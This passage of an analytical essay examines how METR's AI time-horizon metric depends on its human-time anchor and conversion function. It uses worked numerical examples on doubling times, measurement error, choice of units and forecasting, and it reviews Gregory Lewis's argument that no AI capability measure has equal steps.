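Nguyen and Fithian write the chance of success as

log-odds of success = α − β × f(log₂ t)

where α is the system's ability, t is the human time of the task, f is the conversion function and β is the slope. The log-odds are zero at the 50% horizon h, so

f(log₂ h) = α / β

Doubling the horizon adds 1 to log₂ h. This raises f by its steepness s, the amount that f rises for each doubling of human time near that point. Ability therefore has to rise by β × s before the horizon doubles. If ability rises by g a year, then

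doubling time in years = β × s / g

For an invented example, let β be 0.6, which is close to METR's average slope, and let ability rise by 2.4 a year. A gain of 2.4 in log-odds multiplies the odds of success on any given task by 11. The doubling time then depends only on the steepness of f:

| Steepness of f | Gain in ability needed for one doubling | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 3 months |
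| 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.75 months |
| 1.5 | 0.9 | 4.5 months |

Now suppose that all three values occur on the same curve. The steepness is 1 for tasks of up to 2 minutes, 0.25 between 2 and 32 minutes, and 1.5 for longer tasks. The leading system starts with a horizon of 7.5 seconds:

| End of year | Total gain in ability | 50% horizon | Doublings during the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 | 2 minutes | 4 |
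| 2 | 4.8 | 2 hours 8 minutes | 6 |
| 3 | 7.2 | 13.5 hours | 2.7 |

A chart of these horizons would seem to show a breakthrough in the second year and a slowdown in the third, although ability rose by the same amount every year. METR's real tasks have a similar flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes. Its published horizons are mostly free of this distortion and follow ability closely, because METR fits a straight line where the curve bends.

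We can convert METR's doubling times into yearly gains in ability. At METR's average slope, the original doubling time of 212 days corresponds to a gain of 1.0 a year, which multiplies the odds of success on a given task by 2.8. The 131-day doubling time since 2023 corresponds to a gain of 1.6 a year (odds multiplied by 5), and the 89-day doubling time since 2024 to a gain of 2.4 (odds multiplied by 11).

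The slope is in the numerator of the formula for doubling time, so a weak anchor, which has a small slope, makes progress look fast. This is why the doubling time in the MIT study of job tasks was only 2.7 months. Ability in that study rose by about 0.35 a year, which would give a doubling time of 20 months at METR's slope.

### Errors in the anchor

The effect of errors in human times on the trend depends on how the errors vary with task length. In the invented example below, the true horizon starts at one hour and doubles every three months. The other columns show what researchers would report if their human times were wrong. In the fourth column, the recorded time in hours is the true time raised to the power 0.8. In the last column, the recorded times are correct up to two hours, then too short by 10% at 4 hours, 25% at 8 hours and 45% at 16 hours.

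| | True horizon | Every time doubled | Power of 0.8 | Error grows with length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 hour | 2 hours | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| Month 3 | 2 hours | 4 hours | 1.7 hours | 2 hours |
| Month 6 | 4 hours | 8 hours | 3.0 hours | 3.6 hours |
| Month 9 | 8 hours | 16 hours | 5.3 hours | 6 hours |
| Month 12 | 16 hours | 32 hours | 9.2 hours | 8.8 hours |
| Doubling time, months 9 to 12 | 3 months | 3 months | 3.75 months | 5.4 months |
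| Forecast date for 167 hours | Month 22 | Month 19 | Month 28 | Month 35 |

Doubling every human completion time doubles every horizon but does not change the doubling time. Any milestone then arrives one doubling time earlier, here three months. Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, expects roughly this kind of error when researchers time less able people, because he thinks they need a constant multiple of the time that stronger people need. Different groups of baseliners would then produce parallel trend lines. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, the typical spread between people was a factor of 2.3, or 1.2 doublings, which at this doubling time would move a milestone by less than four months.

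Raising the times to a power changes the doubling time, because it multiplies the logarithm of every time by that power. With a power of 0.8, each real doubling counts as only 0.8 of a doubling, so the doubling time rises from 3 months to 3 / 0.8 = 3.75 months. The trend line stays straight, so readers can't detect the error from the line alone. This error can happen when people's estimates are too close to the middle, making short tasks look longer than they are and long tasks look shorter.

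METR's small check on SWE-bench Verified suggests the opposite error, because only the estimates for the short tasks were much too low. The long tasks were two doublings longer than the short ones in measured time, but almost five doublings longer in estimated time. If that tiny sample is representative, horizons in that range would seem to double about two and a half times as often with estimated times as with measured ones.

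In the last column, the error makes progress seem to slow down, although the true horizon keeps doubling every three months. If researchers overestimated how long the longest tasks take instead, progress would seem to speed up. The last two columns are almost equal at month 12, and METR's uncertainty intervals are far too wide to distinguish them, but their forecasts differ by seven months.

ErnestScribbler's reanalysis could not test for an error that depends on task length. Few of METR's longest tasks have measured human times, so such an error could distort the most recent part of the trend, which forecasters use most.

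### Exponential in which unit?

The shape of a trend depends on the unit, as chess ratings show. In the Elo system, a player rated 100 points above an opponent has an expected score of about 64%, whatever the two ratings are. If a player gains 100 points every year, their rating rises in a straight line, but their odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially, multiplying by about 1.8 every year. Both descriptions are correct because, as Lewis explains, Elo is a transformation of an older scale of playing strength on which twice the strength means twice the odds of winning.

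The same is true of time horizons. With a straight conversion function, a steady yearly gain in ability and an exponentially growing horizon are the same fact in different units. The price of the work could be a third unit. Suppose a one-minute task costs $1 and each doubling of human time multiplies the price by 2.4, because longer projects need more senior people. With the slope and yearly gain from the earlier example, and a steepness of 1, the same progress looks like this:

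| Unit | Start | After one year | After two years | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability (log-odds) | 0 | 2.4 | 4.8 | Adds 2.4 a year |
| Human time | 1 minute | 16 minutes | 4 hours 16 minutes | Doubles every 3 months |
| Price of the work | $1 | About $33 | About $1,100 | Doubles every 2.4 months |

If every hour of work cost the same, price would be proportional to human time, and the price of tasks AI can complete would double at the same rate as the human time they take. If price hardly predicted success, as with the freelance programming jobs in SWE-Lancer, the slope of success against price would be close to zero and the estimated doubling time would be implausibly short.

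A commenter on *How to game the METR plot* found it circular to assume that the logarithm of task length is the natural scale for competence and then discover that competence improves linearly. This is partly right, because the logarithm is a choice. But METR's fit does not use release dates, so the logarithms of the horizons could have followed a curve over time. The fact that they lie close to a straight line is a finding about AI progress, but whether this counts as exponential or steady growth depends on the unit.

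Newspapers have compared METR's chart to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Nguyen and Fithian point out that engineers can count transistors, whereas a time horizon is a statistical estimate.

Growth in the time horizon equals growth in capability only if we measure capability in minutes of human time. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, interpret METR's seven-month doubling time as AI systems becoming over three times more capable each year, and they project systems about 5,000 times as capable as GPT-4 by 2030. The quantity that triples each year is the human time of the tasks that systems complete 80% of the time. A 5,000-fold increase in that time is about 12.3 doublings, or 7.2 in log-odds at METR's slope. If GPT-4 succeeded at a task 1% of the time, a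 system that much better would succeed about 93% of the time, which would be an enormous improvement.

The unit also matters for theories of runaway progress. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, studies AI systems that help to build their successors. A common model in this field is

rate of change of A = k × A^r

where A is some measure of capability and k is a constant. If r is 0, A grows linearly. If r is 1, it grows exponentially, and if r is above 1, it reaches infinity at a finite date. The same progress can have different values of r on different measures. With a straight conversion function, steady growth in ability has r = 0, while the horizon that follows from it has r = 1.

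If ability grew exponentially, the horizon h would grow at a rate proportional to h × log h. That is faster than any exponential, but it never reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord thinks modellers have neglected this kind of growth because the usual equation with powers of A cannot produce it. The logarithm of h would grow exponentially in this case. If h instead reached infinity at a finite date, its logarithm would too, so whether growth does this depends less on the unit.

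Steady progress in ability could make the horizon infinite if the conversion function levelled off. In his METR note, Kwa sees a good argument that an AI system as general as a person would have an infinite time horizon. The steepness in the formula would then fall towards zero at long task lengths, and so would the doubling time. The line on METR's chart would become nearly vertical even if AI systems were improving no faster than before.

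### Lewis's case against equal steps

Claims about the speed of progress need an interval scale, which has equal steps as well as the right order. Lewis argues that no measure of AI capability provides one.

He describes two links between a test score and a real capability. The score has to reflect what the test measures, and what the test measures has to reflect the capability. Loose links are enough to rank people, since whoever does better on a mathematics test is probably better at mathematics. Comparing the sizes of gaps requires both links to be almost exact. They are for sprinting, where someone who runs 100 metres in 20 seconds is about half as fast as a professional. But running speed is only loosely related to skill at football, and it is unclear what being twice as good a footballer as Zinedine Zidane would mean.

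The spacing between scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index depends on its logistic formula, but Lewis points out that a straight line with cut-off ends fits the benchmark scores about equally well. A perfect Rasch scale would have meaningful intervals, but they would measure success at answering benchmark questions, and how that relates to real capability is unknown.

Time horizons are the most promising candidate because they have a true zero and meaningful multiples. Lewis rejects them because, if equal numbers of minutes were equal steps in capability, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.6 would be a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5. The two models' horizons are 293 and 719 minutes in the results he uses. The estimate for Opus 4.6 is very uncertain, but the step from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5 has the same problem with less uncertain estimates. This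 happens with any steadily doubling quantity, because the latest doubling always adds as much as the whole history before it.

Using the logarithm of the horizon avoids this result, and Lewis suggests it may be the better scale because the time a person needs for a task grows exponentially with the gap between the task's difficulty and the person's ability. He can do a sum from the times tables much faster than a child who has not learned them, but might need weeks to answer a question from a doctoral mathematics exam. Few people would say he is thousands of times better at mathematics than the child, or thousands of times worse than a doctoral student. Psychologists also find that human response times roughly follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. If Lewis is right, the exponential growth in METR's chart mostly reflects how people complete tasks, and AI ability has grown roughly linearly.

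He presents this as one interpretation and accepts that the numbers are also consistent with others. He also concedes that our intuitions contain some information about the size of steps in capability. Capability is surely closer to linear in Epoch AI's index than in that index raised to the power of 250. Such intuitions can support rough claims about large gaps, such as that the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4 was bigger than the step from one minor release to the next, but not a claim that progress sped up by 40%.

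### The usefulness of a practical unit

A unit of measurement can be useful even if equal increases in it don't mean equal improvements. Doubling an electric car's range from 200 to 400 kilometres doesn't make it twice as good, but a driver can use the range to work out which trips the car can make. Similarly, it is informative to know that an AI system completes half of the tasks that take a skilled person a day, even if nobody knows how much more capability those tasks require than hour-long ones.

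*AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* argues that most benchmarks are mixed collections of tasks, so the meaning of a ten-point gain depends on which tasks the designer chose. The essay accepts such scores for rough rankings and for recording milestones, but not for interpreting slopes, detecting speed-ups or extending trends. It treats measures with natural units as more trustworthy, including METR's time horizon, the profits an AI agent makes, and studies of how much faster people work with AI. The essay discloses that its author is a friend of one of the people who worked on the time horizons.

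A natural unit such as human completion time makes a single horizon meaningful and makes the ratio of two horizons a ratio of task lengths. The unit alone doesn't make the trend's slope a measure of progress in capability. The essay's greater trust in METR's scale is therefore justified for claims about task length, but it needs a further argument for claims about how quickly AI is improving.

Lewis considers one such argument, that since employers pay for labour by the hour, a system that can do tasks twice as long might be about twice as productive. He doesn't think the idea is crazy, but he finds the evidence for it weak. While METR's horizon rose from about one hour to about five, METR's studies of software engineers gave results from a 20% slowdown to a 20% speed-up, with many caveats. He also thinks AI agents have since changed how programmers work, but the horizon didn't jump when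 that happened.

He prefers economic measures, which he calls the least bad. What customers pay for a better model shows what the improvement is worth to them, and a doubling of unemployment is easy to understand. But these measures respond late, and they also reflect competition, investment and the rest of the economy. They are better for judging the effects of AI than for comparing two systems released in the same month.

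### What survives a change of anchor

The ranking of systems changes least when the anchor changes. As long as the function that converts ability to a horizon always rises, a system with higher ability has a longer horizon under any anchor. Likewise, if ability stops rising, the horizon stops growing in every unit. If all systems share one slope and attempt the same tasks equally often, the system with the higher overall score also has the higher ability, so human time doesn't affect the ranking.

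The ranking of systems is less reliable if their success curves have different slopes, because the curves can then cross. The ranking can also depend on the anchor when the systems attempted different tasks and human time is the only basis for comparing those tasks.

Doubling times based on different anchors can't be compared as measures of speed, even when each is calculated correctly in its own unit. METR's doubling time since 2024 is 89 days (2.9 months) and the MIT study's is 2.7 months, but the yearly gain in log-odds behind METR's figure is about seven times as large as the gain behind the MIT study's.

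Whether progress appears to accelerate also depends on the anchor. In the example with three levels of steepness, a constant gain in ability produced a year of faster measured progress and then a slower one. Lewis suspects that something similar explains part of the speed-up that both Epoch AI's index and METR's horizon show in 2024, when harder benchmarks with many reasoning steps became common. He estimates that benchmarks released since 2024 separate strong from weak systems about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones. METR's suite has a similar transition from the quick SWAA questions to the longer HCAST tasks. If the longer tasks magnify differences between systems, steady progress looks faster once systems reach them.

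Lewis calls his evidence far from conclusive, because the benchmarks could have become sharper while the index still measured ability correctly. The explanation also fits METR's data poorly in one respect. GPT-4 had already moved past the SWAA tasks in 2023, with a horizon of about four minutes, yet METR's doubling time is shorter for systems since 2024 than for those since 2023. The join could explain a break around GPT-4 more easily than one a year later. A stronger test would compare the same old and new systems on tasks that separate them equally sharply. WeirdML, a benchmark that separates systems less sharply, showed no speed-up when Epoch AI checked it.

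Extrapolated dates depend on both the unit and the shape of the curve beyond the existing data. Researchers disagree about that shape even when they use METR's units. Moss found that four growth paths fit the time horizons about equally well, and *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fits a model in which growth levels off unless new breakthroughs arrive.

A commenter on *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* asked whether a distorted scale matters if the trend on it has been straight so far. For a forecast in the same unit, it may not. A forecaster who wants to know when AI systems will complete tasks of 167 hours doesn't need equal steps in capability. The forecast does need the conversion function to continue as before. Suppose the leading system has a horizon of 16 hours, the slope is 0.6 and ability keeps rising by 2.4 a year:

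| Steepness of f beyond 16 hours | Time until the horizon reaches 167 hours |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.5 months |
| 1 | 10 months |
| 1.5 | 15 months |

All three forecasts agree with every result on tasks of up to 16 hours.
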